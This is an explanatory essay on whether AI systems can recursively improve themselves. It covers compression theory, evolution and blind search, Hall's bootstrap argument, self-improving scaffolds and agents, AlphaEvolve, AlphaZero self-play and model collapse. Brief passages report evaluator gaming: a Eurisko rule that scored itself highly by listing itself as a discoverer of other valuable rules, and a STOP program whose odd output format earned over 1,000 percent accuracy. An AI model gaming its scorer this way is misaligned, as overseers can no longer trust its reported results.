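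For example, suppose a file contains a million random-looking bits followed by the short key that generated them. A compressor that sees the whole file can store just the key. A predictor that reads from the beginning sees only random-looking bits, and has to guess all of them before it reaches the key. Many patterns are very hard to find, even though they are easy to check once known. A system looking for improvements to its own design may face the same problem.

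Yoran and colleagues tested the harder skill directly by asking models to write the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. On real text, sound and DNA, Llama 3.1 405B's programs failed to reproduce the sequence 78 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40 percent of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date. The researchers also trained small models on artificial sequences. These models did much better on sequences of that kind, but little of the gain carried over to real data.

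### Choosing what to learn from

A system that improves by finding patterns has to choose where to look for them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe this choice as one of the bottlenecks to building recursively self-improving systems. A system that looks for whatever it predicts worst can get stuck on television static, which is always surprising but contains no pattern to learn, while one that looks for what it predicts best keeps returning to patterns it has already learned.

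Schmidhuber earlier proposed rewarding compression progress, the number of bits a system saves by learning something new, counting both the data and the system's own model. Random noise yields no saving, and neither does a lesson the system has already learned. A system can measure this progress only after learning, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as the compression progress a system can expect from further effort. They ask whether past progress predicts future progress.

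They imagine a system that spends more and more effort on a piece of data and occasionally finds a shorter description. Under two common assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another discovery falls roughly as

2^(−s)

where s is the time since the last discovery, on a special scale measured in bits. Each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter. On this account, a system should work on whatever has most recently given it a new insight and drop what has stopped doing so.

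The scale is a serious limitation because it converts bits into running time through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible. To see whether the trend appears in practice, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer, including about 2.3 billion programs in one language, for up to 100,000 steps each. In all three, the longer an output had gone without a shorter description being found, the less it could still be compressed on average. These programs were tiny, though, and nobody has shown that AI research follows the same trend.

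Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that some parts of the world, such as biology and the weather, have patterns at many levels, where each discovery leads to new puzzles. In those areas, a long history of progress might be a good sign of more to come. They leave open how a world would have to be structured to allow endless progress. Self-improvement could also stall early if a system runs short of patterns it can find with the resources it has.

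### Pattern-matching and reasoning

Many critics accept that language models match patterns but deny that this amounts to reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made an influential case for this view in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested models that write out their reasoning, using puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

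Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were hard enough, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. One model could solve that puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. This is probably because the Tower of Hanoi is much more common in textbooks and on the web.

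Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointing out that the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that writing out every move for a tall tower could exceed a model's output limit. When he asked instead for a short program that solves the tower, models could write one. He later described the reply as partly a joke, but he was right that the larger river crossings are impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another reply, found that models could solve very large river crossings when a solution existed, but still had trouble with towers of about eight disks, even when working in stages.

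The chance of an error also grows with the length of the solution, and a single wrong move ruins it. A system that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36 percent of the time, even if it understood the rule.

The dispute is partly about what "pattern" means. If pattern-matching means recalling something similar from training, it falls short of reasoning. But in Solomonoff's sense, the general solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a pattern, since a program of a few lines generates the moves for any number of disks. A model that can solve the puzzle with five disks but doesn't recognize that the same rule works for ten has missed a pattern. On this reading, Shojaee and colleagues found a weakness in particular models, not a flaw in the view that intelligence is pattern-finding.

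The ARC-AGI tests are better suited to distinguishing recall from the discovery of new rules. Chollet designed the first version in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that the best models scored about 98 percent on this version by 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of them, while the best model at the time scored about 0.5 percent.

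By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up. It scored 99.9 percent with memory-management software that OpenAI had designed. The difference shows that the result depends on the surrounding system as well as the model. The scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems can only repeat patterns from their training data, although the foundation does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The scores also do not show that the same systems can find patterns in an open research problem, where they get no feedback from an environment when they succeed.

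### Conjecture and induction

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people learn by guessing at theories and then trying to refute them, rather than by extracting patterns from observations. Deutsch agrees, and gives an example in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). For most of his life, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19. He was not surprised when the years began with 20, because he understood how calendars work. Someone who only extended the pattern would have expected another year beginning with 19.

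Solomonoff's method handles this case well. A program that adds one to the year reproduces all the old dates and then gives 2000. A program that always begins with 19 needs a special rule for what to do after 1999, so it is probably longer and gets less weight. The method resembles Popper's account in that it begins with a list of possible theories and discards those that the data refute. But it then assigns probabilities to the surviving theories, with higher ones for simpler theories, whereas Popper denied that evidence makes a theory probable at all.

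Deutsch also distinguishes prediction from explanation. An ancient astronomer could predict the positions of the planets by adding more and more circles to their orbits, without knowing why they moved. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that a complicated theory built to fit the data gets less weight than a more elegant theory like that of Copernicus, because it is longer. This tends to favor good explanations, but a short program could still predict well without anyone understanding it.

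His objection is stronger against actual machines. Solomonoff's method never has to invent a theory, because every computable theory is on its list from the start. A real system cannot search the whole list and must come up with a few promising candidates. Solomonoff's method gives a way to compare candidates but almost no guidance on how to think of them, which is the creative part of science that Popper and Deutsch emphasise. This is an obstacle to RSI only if machines cannot make good conjectures, in which case being good at predicting text will not be enough.

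### Patterns in a system's own design

AI research has already made progress by finding patterns in how AI systems learn. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find a rule for which combination would work best with a given amount of computing power. They concluded that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. They used the rule to design Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power.

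People found that rule, but the training records were data like any others, and nothing in the theory prevents a machine from finding such a rule in records of its own training. If the rule leads to a model that is better at finding patterns, the new model can look for rules that the old one missed. The pattern-finding view supports RSI mainly because, on this view, a system can study its own design, and for any computable pattern-finder, a better one is possible.

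This does not mean that a particular system could have found DeepMind's rule. Chinchilla could compress Wikipedia to 8 percent of its size, but to improve on its own design it would have had to choose which models to train, get the computing power to train them, and recognise what the results had in common. Self-improvement also takes more than finding patterns. Rathmanner and Hutter describe optimal intelligence as optimal inference combined with optimal decisions, as in AIXI. A system that discovers a better design still has to build it and check that it works.

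## Whether a system below human level can improve itself

A system can find a better design without understanding the one it has. It needs only a way to produce variations and a test that picks out the better ones. Evolution works like this. Mutations change genes at random, the animals that survive and breed pass their genes on, and over hundreds of millions of years this process produced human intelligence. Evolution has no intelligence, so in principle a process needs no minimum level of intelligence to produce greater intelligence.

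A short computer program could do something similar by listing every possible piece of code, shortest first, and testing each for a limited time. If the time limit kept increasing and the test were good, the program would eventually find any improvement that exists. The pattern-finding reply concludes only that nobody can rule out a self-improving system below human level, and this example supports that conclusion. It does not make such a system likely, because the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

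### What blind search costs

Suppose an improvement requires 100 particular bits of code to be right. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, so a computer testing a billion a second would need up to 40 trillion years. If the improvement instead comes in ten steps of ten bits each, and each correct step raises the test score, the computer needs at most 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 tests and finishes in about ten microseconds. Blind search is therefore practical only where small steps lead to the goal and each one raises the score. An intelligent system also needs fewer tests because it picks candidates that are more likely to work.

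Evolution had an enormous number of trials. A rough calculation, similar to one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, starts from about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals. If simulating a neuron takes 1,000 FLOPs a second, simulating a billion years of evolution takes about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOPs. A billion V100 processors would take about 100 trillion years to do this much computation.

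Engineers might need far less computation than this, because they can select directly for intelligence, rather than for survival and reproduction as evolution did, and they need not simulate insects. But the calculation omits the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Bostrom also points out a selection effect. Even if intelligent life appears on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how likely it was lives on such a planet. Human existence therefore shows that blind search can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

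Hall finds it puzzling that evolution got so far. Each new structure increases the number of possible further changes, so the search should have become hopeless at about the stage of single-celled life. He infers that evolution has some technique that keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it. Part of the technique may be that genes can reuse whole structures. A mutation in a single gene can make a fruit fly grow legs where its antennae should be. The fly has no use for these legs, but they show that a small change can reproduce a complicated part that already works.

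### Learning programs that ran out of steam

Hall's evidence on the other side comes from the history of AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. Two years later, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program meant to learn from experience in a general way. It inspired useful work on logic and planning but never achieved that kind of learning. According to Hall, later programs either learned only within an area their programmers had defined, or were general but "learned" only when someone reprogrammed them.

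Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest. AM, from the 1970s, began with elementary ideas about sets and used rules of thumb to vary and combine them, which led it to concepts such as prime numbers. It could not change the rules, and its discoveries dwindled as it moved away from the ideas they suited. Lenat designed its successor, Eurisko, to revise its own rules as well, making it an early attempt at RSI. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game. But one of Eurisko's new rules earned a high score by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable rules, and Eurisko's progress also stalled. Hall sees the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection.

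The "bootstrap fallacy" is a generalisation from such failures. Hall accepts that many programs cannot improve themselves indefinitely, but asks whether this must be true of all programs. He uses the word *universality* for a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. A program below that level could still improve itself for many rounds, and even a mind that could build its own equal might fall short of it.

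He gives several reasons to doubt that any system is universal. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Any fast learner also needs built-in assumptions about what to look for, which restrict what it can learn. He thinks universality is possible mainly because of the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the community tries many assumptions and eventually replaces the bad ones. A machine as capable as a researcher could be copied to form a similar community.

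Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it. He suggests that the average person may be just below the threshold, because researchers need an IQ of about 140. This is weak evidence for a threshold, since who becomes a scientist doesn't tell us whether a community of people with an IQ of 120 would stop making discoveries. Science also differs from the self-rewriting machine in most accounts of RSI, because scientists have greatly improved their instruments, methods and theories while their brains have stayed much the same.

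### Compilers and IQ

Ted Chiang argues against self-improving AI in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. One of his examples is a compiler that compiles itself, which soon stops improving, like the one in Yampolskiy's illustration. But a compiler has to preserve what a program does, so it can make a chess program faster without being allowed to give it a better way to choose moves. An AI that rewrites itself is free to make that kind of change. The example shows that self-application is not enough for RSI, but it leaves open whether a system with more freedom could do better.

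Chiang's other argument is that nobody with an IQ of 160 knows how to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, although this should be easier than creating a superhuman mind. If intelligent beings could increase intelligence, he reasons, we should already see successes at the low end.

A few measures have raised human intelligence. Iodised salt, for example, has raised children's IQs where the local food lacks iodine, though it corrects a deficiency and does not improve a healthy brain. The more important reply is that brains are very hard to experiment on. Nobody can copy a brain, change one part, test the copy overnight and delete it if the change fails. Developers do this with software every day, and they have made programs more capable many times over, which is the kind of success at the low end of intelligence that Chiang asks for. He does accept that human civilisation as a whole improves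 itself recursively, through inventions such as better notation for numbers, a view close to Hall's.

### A threshold of self-knowledge

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a different threshold, based on an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s, von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things evolve into more complex forms. He suggested that a machine must reach some minimum complexity before it can build others as complex as itself or more so, and that any machine below this level can build only simpler ones.

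Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor and a tape that describes it. The constructor follows the tape to build a second constructor, then copies the tape for it. A program can contain its own description in much the same way. A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code without reading the file. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that quines exist in every general-purpose programming language. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the same technique to construct a program that can simulate its own code and then modify it.

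They call this ability *introspection* and suggest that fully autonomous, sustained self-improvement requires it. They consider present language models only "quasi-introspective". The models can monitor their own reasoning to some extent, but there is no evidence that the models can fully access or change their own workings. Below the threshold, improvement may remain partial or depend on outside help. They present this as a hypothesis and do not put a number on the threshold.

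Evolution produced brains without having a model of itself, so improvement in general doesn't require introspection. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could answer that natural selection acts on animals from outside, so it isn't autonomous self-improvement. But a complete self-description may also be less useful than it sounds. A coding agent can already open a file containing a model's weights, and the hard part is knowing which of the billions of numbers to change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, so even a fully introspective system would often have to test a change to find out whether it helps.

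### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolds

Experiments with language models make it possible to look for a threshold directly. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, asked models to improve the program that calls them. Such a program, known as a *scaffold*, decides what to ask the model and what to do with its answers. The starting scaffold asked for several improved versions of a piece of code and kept the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran it on its own code, ran the resulting scaffold on itself, and so on:

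Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the scaffold after t rounds, L is the language model and û is the evaluator, which gives a scaffold the average score of the solutions it produces. People wrote the scoring rules, and the model's weights never changed.

The main task used strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions was odd or even, but some labels were wrong. A solution had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new problems rose over the first three rounds, though scores in single runs could fall. Three rounds are too few to show whether the gains were growing or shrinking. One improved scaffold also worked on tasks it had not been tuned for. It scored 75 percent on random logic puzzles, compared with 21 percent for the original, but gained less than two points on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

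By contrast, the weaker models' average scores fell as they revised the scaffold. GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65 percent against 61, but only 3 of its 25 runs gained at least 3 percent. Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

One of GPT-3.5's mistakes, proposing random replacements in a few lines of code, shows why the scaffold was harder to improve than a solution to the task. If each line has a 1 percent chance of damage, a five-line solution stays intact 95 percent of the time, but a 60-line scaffold only 55 percent. This resembles von Neumann's threshold, since a weak improver damages its successor. But the threshold for this task lay between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and neither model was near human level as a researcher. Zelikman and colleagues add that a stronger scaffold or a larger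 budget might let a weaker model succeed, so the threshold need not depend on the model alone.

The evaluator caused problems here, as it had for Eurisko. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale. Their system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes on programming tasks instead of proving that they help. It starts with one coding agent, built around a fixed language model, that can run commands and edit files. A second model reads the record of a failed task and suggests an improvement, which the agent writes into its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks agents to modify next. The system is most likely to pick agents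 with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick nearly any agent in the archive.

The initial agent solved 20 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. It had learned to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
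|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative for RSI. When the original agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points, so recursion accounts for about a third of the total gain. The improved agents were also less likely to break their successors, which is a more direct sign of recursion. In the full system, 51 percent of the agents produced could still edit code, compared with about 33 percent when the original agent made every change.

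Gains soon tapered off in the version with a fixed modifier, while the full system kept improving for longer. Its progress was uneven, with two drops in score along the line of agents that led to the best one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. Recursion seems to have delayed diminishing returns here, but there is no sign that progress accelerated.

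The SWE-bench scores may be unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some problems from SWE-bench Verified, the version used in the experiment. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults affect every row of the table, so they cast more doubt on the scores than on the differences between them. On Polyglot, the gap is similar, at ten points, and three runs of the full system varied by only about two points.

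Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent's SWE-bench score rose from 19 to 59.5 percent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only a little over one point with each of two other models. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. An agent that does well on the tests may not be the one whose descendants do best.

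### Better code and better weights

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses a similar search to improve code for mathematics and engineering. In the process described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies the instructions, the first version of the code and the evaluator. Language models then propose changes, and the best-scoring programs become the starting points for new ones. The models often write a program that searches for the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that such a program can then run on a large scale with little computing power.

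The results can be better than anything people have found. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the standard method and 49 by the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 38 cases and improved on it in 14.

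AlphaEvolve does not get better at finding algorithms each time it finds one. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), it modified a program that takes about five hours to calculate a bound on how fast matrix multiplication can be. Each new program started from the best solution its parent had found, so the solutions improved while AlphaEvolve stayed the same. A separate check in exact arithmetic then confirmed the bound.

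A feedback loop exists, but it is longer and weaker. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do one calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent. With a saving of that size, the next model arrives only slightly sooner, much as faster chips helped Intel's engineers only a little in Yudkowsky's example.

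None of these systems changed the weights of its language model. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that changes weights, though not its own. Over several weeks and four rounds, AI agents ran the post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training) of a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. They proposed changes, launched training runs and decided what to keep, without human intervention. An internal test guided the search, and NVIDIA's public leaderboard for a reasoning contest provided an outside check.

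| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard | Leaderboard gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on its final score, and the best human entry scored 0.87. The model improved less in later rounds than in earlier ones, though the scores are rounded to two decimals, so the difference could be small.

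Shrinking gains here are only weak evidence about RSI, because the process was not fully recursive. Every round began from the same human-written starting point, and the model being trained did none of the research. Only a set of instructions about what to try carried over from one round to the next.

Those instructions did improve in one important respect. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mostly through better results on equations, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system then switched to looking for changes that raised the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. *A-Evolve-Training* treats this as a discovery about how to do the research. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* adds that the finding comes from one model and one benchmark, and that nobody has replicated it.

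Other tests of automated post-training give a less favourable picture. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small models within a limited budget. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the developers' own versions of these models solved 29 percent on average, while the versions trained by agents solved at most 3 percent. Developers can use far more data and computing power, so the gap does not reflect skill alone. Agents come closer in programming. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that outperformed the other automated systems on all four small models tested and brought one of the models close to its developer's version at writing code.

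### Systems with uneven abilities

AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a single scale from below to above human level doesn't describe them well. AlphaEvolve improved on a method that no one had beaten for half a century, but people had to choose the problem and write the evaluator. Whether a system can improve itself depends on how good it is at the particular tasks involved. STOP needed a model that could revise a program without breaking it, and a model can do this while being much worse than people at most other things.

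This also undermines one of Hall's reasons for expecting slow progress. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI in 2007. Language models turned out to be unusually good at programming, partly because tests can check code automatically. Since an AI system is largely made of code, it can start to work on its own design while still weak in other areas.

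The remaining tasks are hard to check. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's own opinion of its work, and find that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator is most reliable. They describe choosing a research direction as a bottleneck that keeps people involved. The difficulty lies partly in judging whether a direction was good and partly in deciding what is worth evaluating.

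People can fill such gaps. A system that writes and tests code while people choose the goals can still contribute to its own improvement, although the result depends on both the system and the people. Without that help, its weakest necessary skill may halt its progress, and practice at its strong skills will not always help. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their system only on Python tasks, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python than one evolved on several languages, but worse at the other languages.

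A system might also learn to judge its own progress better, as the agents in *A-Evolve-Training* did when they stopped trusting their internal test. But they could tell the test was misleading only because NVIDIA's leaderboard gave them a second score to compare it with.

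## Arguments that a system cannot raise its own level from within

Several formal arguments concern *closed systems*, which receive no new data, feedback or judgement from an outside source such as NVIDIA's leaderboard. They conclude that such a system cannot improve, or can improve only up to a limit set by what it already contains. Few working AI systems are completely closed. But if these arguments are right, a system that learns nothing new from outside will gain little by redesigning itself.

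### Processing adds no information

The simplest of these arguments rests on a theorem known as the *data processing inequality*. It concerns mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness who is right 90 percent of the time reports the result. The report removes about 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty about the toss. A newspaper then writes an article based only on the report. If X is the toss, Y the report and Z the article, then

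I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This holds whenever Z depends on X only through Y. The journalists' article cannot contain more than 0.53 bits about the toss, however cleverly they analyse the report.

The argument against self-improvement then runs:

1. A closed system can only process the information it already has.
2. Processing adds no information.
3. A system has to gain information to become more capable.
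4. Therefore a closed system cannot make itself more capable.

The first two premises are true of information about the outside world. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example of what they rule out. A person privately chooses one of two goals, and a machine has to act on the chosen one. If everything the machine can observe would be the same either way, it cannot work out the choice by reasoning, though it could learn it from a single truthful message.

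The third premise is false. A 200-digit number has only one set of prime factors, so in the technical sense the factors add no information to the number, but they can still be very hard to find. In 2005 a German team factored RSA-200, a 200-digit number from a public challenge, using roughly as much computation as one processor of the time could do in 75 years. Multiplying the factors to check the answer takes a fraction of a second. A program that discovers a faster way to factor numbers becomes more capable without learning any new fact about the outside world.

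Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the inequality but also deny that it settles which methods will succeed. In one of their examples, a list of n positions contains a single 1. The whole list reveals where the 1 is, but a system with time to inspect only b positions learns on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

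With 1,024 positions, inspecting half yields 5.5 bits and inspecting them all yields 10. The inequality fixes the total at 10 bits but does not determine how much of it a given system can extract.

A stronger version of the argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. If a closed system runs without random input, its millionth successor can be described as the result of running the first system for a million generations. The successor can therefore be only slightly more complex than the original, by about 20 bits to specify the number of generations plus a fixed overhead. Legg proved that more general predictors must be more complex, so such a system cannot become much more general in his sense. But Legg's result doesn't limit speed, so a successor no more complex than its ancestor could find in a minute a pattern that would have taken the ancestor a century.

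### Learning Go and chess from the rules

DeepMind's game-playing programs show how much a system can gain without outside data. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned partly from games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started with only the rules and played random moves at first. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. According to Discover, it was ready to overtake its predecessor after 36 hours. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program 100 games to 0 after the three days.

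Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, with a program called AlphaZero. Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A search uses these to explore possible continuations and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides with these until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

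(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the network to predict the result, and the second trains it to choose the moves that the search preferred. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Within one game, each gain therefore helps to produce the next, although people wrote the training algorithm and it never changed.

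| Game | Program overtaken | Training time needed | Later match of 100 games (won, drawn, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28, 72, 0 against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | Less than 2 hours | 90, 2, 8 against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 60, 0, 40 against AlphaGo Zero |

The times are short partly because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. Critics objected that the match conditions, including a fixed minute per move, handicapped Stockfish. In a later match with normal time controls, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by searching more positions.

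The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in the sense of the data processing inequality, AlphaZero learned nothing about chess that the rules didn't already contain. Its network holds millions of numbers, but on perfectly repeatable hardware, the training program and the seed for its random choices would be enough to reproduce them. Still, a system can go far beyond its starting level by working out the consequences of what it already has.

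Chess is unusually well suited to improvement from within, because its rules let a program simulate any game and find out who won. A closed system studying medicine would have no such rules for calculating whether a new drug works.

### Benthall's limits on prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that prediction is an essential part of intelligence and that a system can do little to improve its predictions by rewriting its own code. He represents a predictor by Bayes' rule:

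P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads five times in a row. The rule gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent, that it is two-headed. Someone who has calculated this correctly cannot improve the estimate by thinking harder, and needs to see another toss.

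Benthall considers four things a predictor might improve. It can calculate more accurately, but only up to perfect accuracy. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior by reasoning, because the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data. It can get better data, with no known bound, but only from its surroundings. He concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, which may become harder to find as it goes on.

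The coin example makes the limit on accuracy look closer than it usually is, because the exact answer takes only seconds to calculate. Exact Bayesian calculation is intractable for most realistic problems, so real systems have to approximate, and nobody knows in general how much better their approximations could become. AlphaZero improved entirely by calculating better on fixed hardware, without any outside data.

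Benthall's treatment of the prior is also stricter than AI practice. A neural network's architecture acts partly as a prior, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers often change architectures and keep those that predict better in tests. A strict Bayesian would say that they had a broader prior all along and were learning from data. On that view, redesigning a network is one way to approximate the ideal calculation more closely, and Benthall doesn't estimate how much improvement this allows. He says the argument is not decisive, and he directs it against an intelligence explosion rather than against all RSI.

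### Training on a model's own output

A language model seems to offer an easy way to close the loop, since it can write text for its successor to learn from. Zenil and colleagues show why this achieves nothing by itself. If text comes from a model with distribution Q, a successor with distribution R has an average loss of

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no successor can remove. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the original, and is zero only if they are identical. The best successor is therefore an exact copy. If the original answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, so does the copy.

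They then suppose that a share α of each round's training data comes from a fixed outside source P, such as human writing. Each round multiplies the gap between the model and P by 1 − α, so the fraction left after t rounds is

(1 − α₀) × (1 − α₁) × ... × (1 − αₜ₋₁)

Chen and colleagues report an "impossibility result" by Zenil, under which self-training can improve without bound only with an outside signal that does not fade to zero or a different kind of architecture. The current version of Zenil's paper corrects the claim about the signal. In this model, the gap closes if the outside shares from all rounds add up to infinity, even if the share itself fades to zero. If the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the gap remains after 99 rounds, and the rest keeps shrinking towards zero. If it falls from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the gap always remains.

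Small samples also make a model's outputs less diverse. Suppose each new model reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the previous model, with no outside data. The chance that two random outputs differ, a simple measure of diversity, then falls on average by a fraction 1/N in each round. With 100 samples a round, about 37 percent of the original diversity is left after 100 rounds, and eventually the model gives the same output every time.

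These results assume that a successor only imitates and that nobody filters what it learns from. Even when the outside data close the gap, the model matches human writing but never surpasses it. The mathematics therefore applies to retraining on unfiltered output, but not to self-play, programs selected by trusted tests, or proofs accepted by a checker. Zenil and colleagues make this exception because in each case something other than the model determines what counts as success. If a reliable checker discards the wrong answers of the model that is right 70 percent of the time, the model's successor learns only from correct answers and can do better.

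The paper's full title claims that self-improvement and the Singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues define this broadly as building and testing explicit structures, such as programs or equations, so a neural network that does this qualifies. They also write that developers have already adopted methods of this kind in systems such as Fable and Astra. By their own account, then, AI companies are already working on what they say is needed.

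### Model collapse and later results

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models lose diversity in practice when they are repeatedly trained on generated data. Rare features of the original data disappear, an effect called *model collapse*. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the process to photocopying a photocopy until the fine detail is gone. For example, if a word appears in one sentence in a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that only reproduces what is in a sample without the word will never use it, so its successors cannot learn it.

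Model collapse occurs when each model's output replaces the original training data, but Zenil and colleagues cite later work in which keeping the original data and adding the generated data to it prevented the damage. If every round adds as much generated text as there was human text at the start, the human share falls to a tenth after nine rounds, but every rare word is still in the training set. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting generated text in training data, lists further studies of when retraining is stable and which mixtures of real and generated data work best. Collapse is therefore a risk of one way of training, and developers can avoid it by keeping the original data.

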